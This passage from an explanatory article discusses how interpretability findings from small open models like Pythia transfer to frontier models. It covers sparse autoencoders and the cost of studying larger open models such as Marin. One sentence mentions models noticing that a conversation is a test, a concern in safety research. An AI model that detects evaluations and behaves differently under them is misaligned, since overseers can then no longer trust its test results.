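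Results can fail to carry over between models in one family, even when all were trained on identical data. They are even less likely to carry over to frontier models, which are far larger, have much longer post-training and work for hours as agents. Some behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as noticing that a conversation is a test, may hardly occur in a model of Pythia's size.

Methods developed on these models have carried over to other models better than particular findings have. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and, within a year, to Claude. Doubts about the method also spread from work on Pythia to work on Google's and Meta's models. Checking such methods on small models takes little compute, and researchers still use these models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) includes tests on Pythia-160M.

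Olmo 3 and Marin now offer training data and checkpoints for models closer in size to those that companies deploy, but studying these larger models is more expensive. Running Marin's 535-billion-parameter model once over all of its training text, to see what it had memorized, would cost about $1.5 million.
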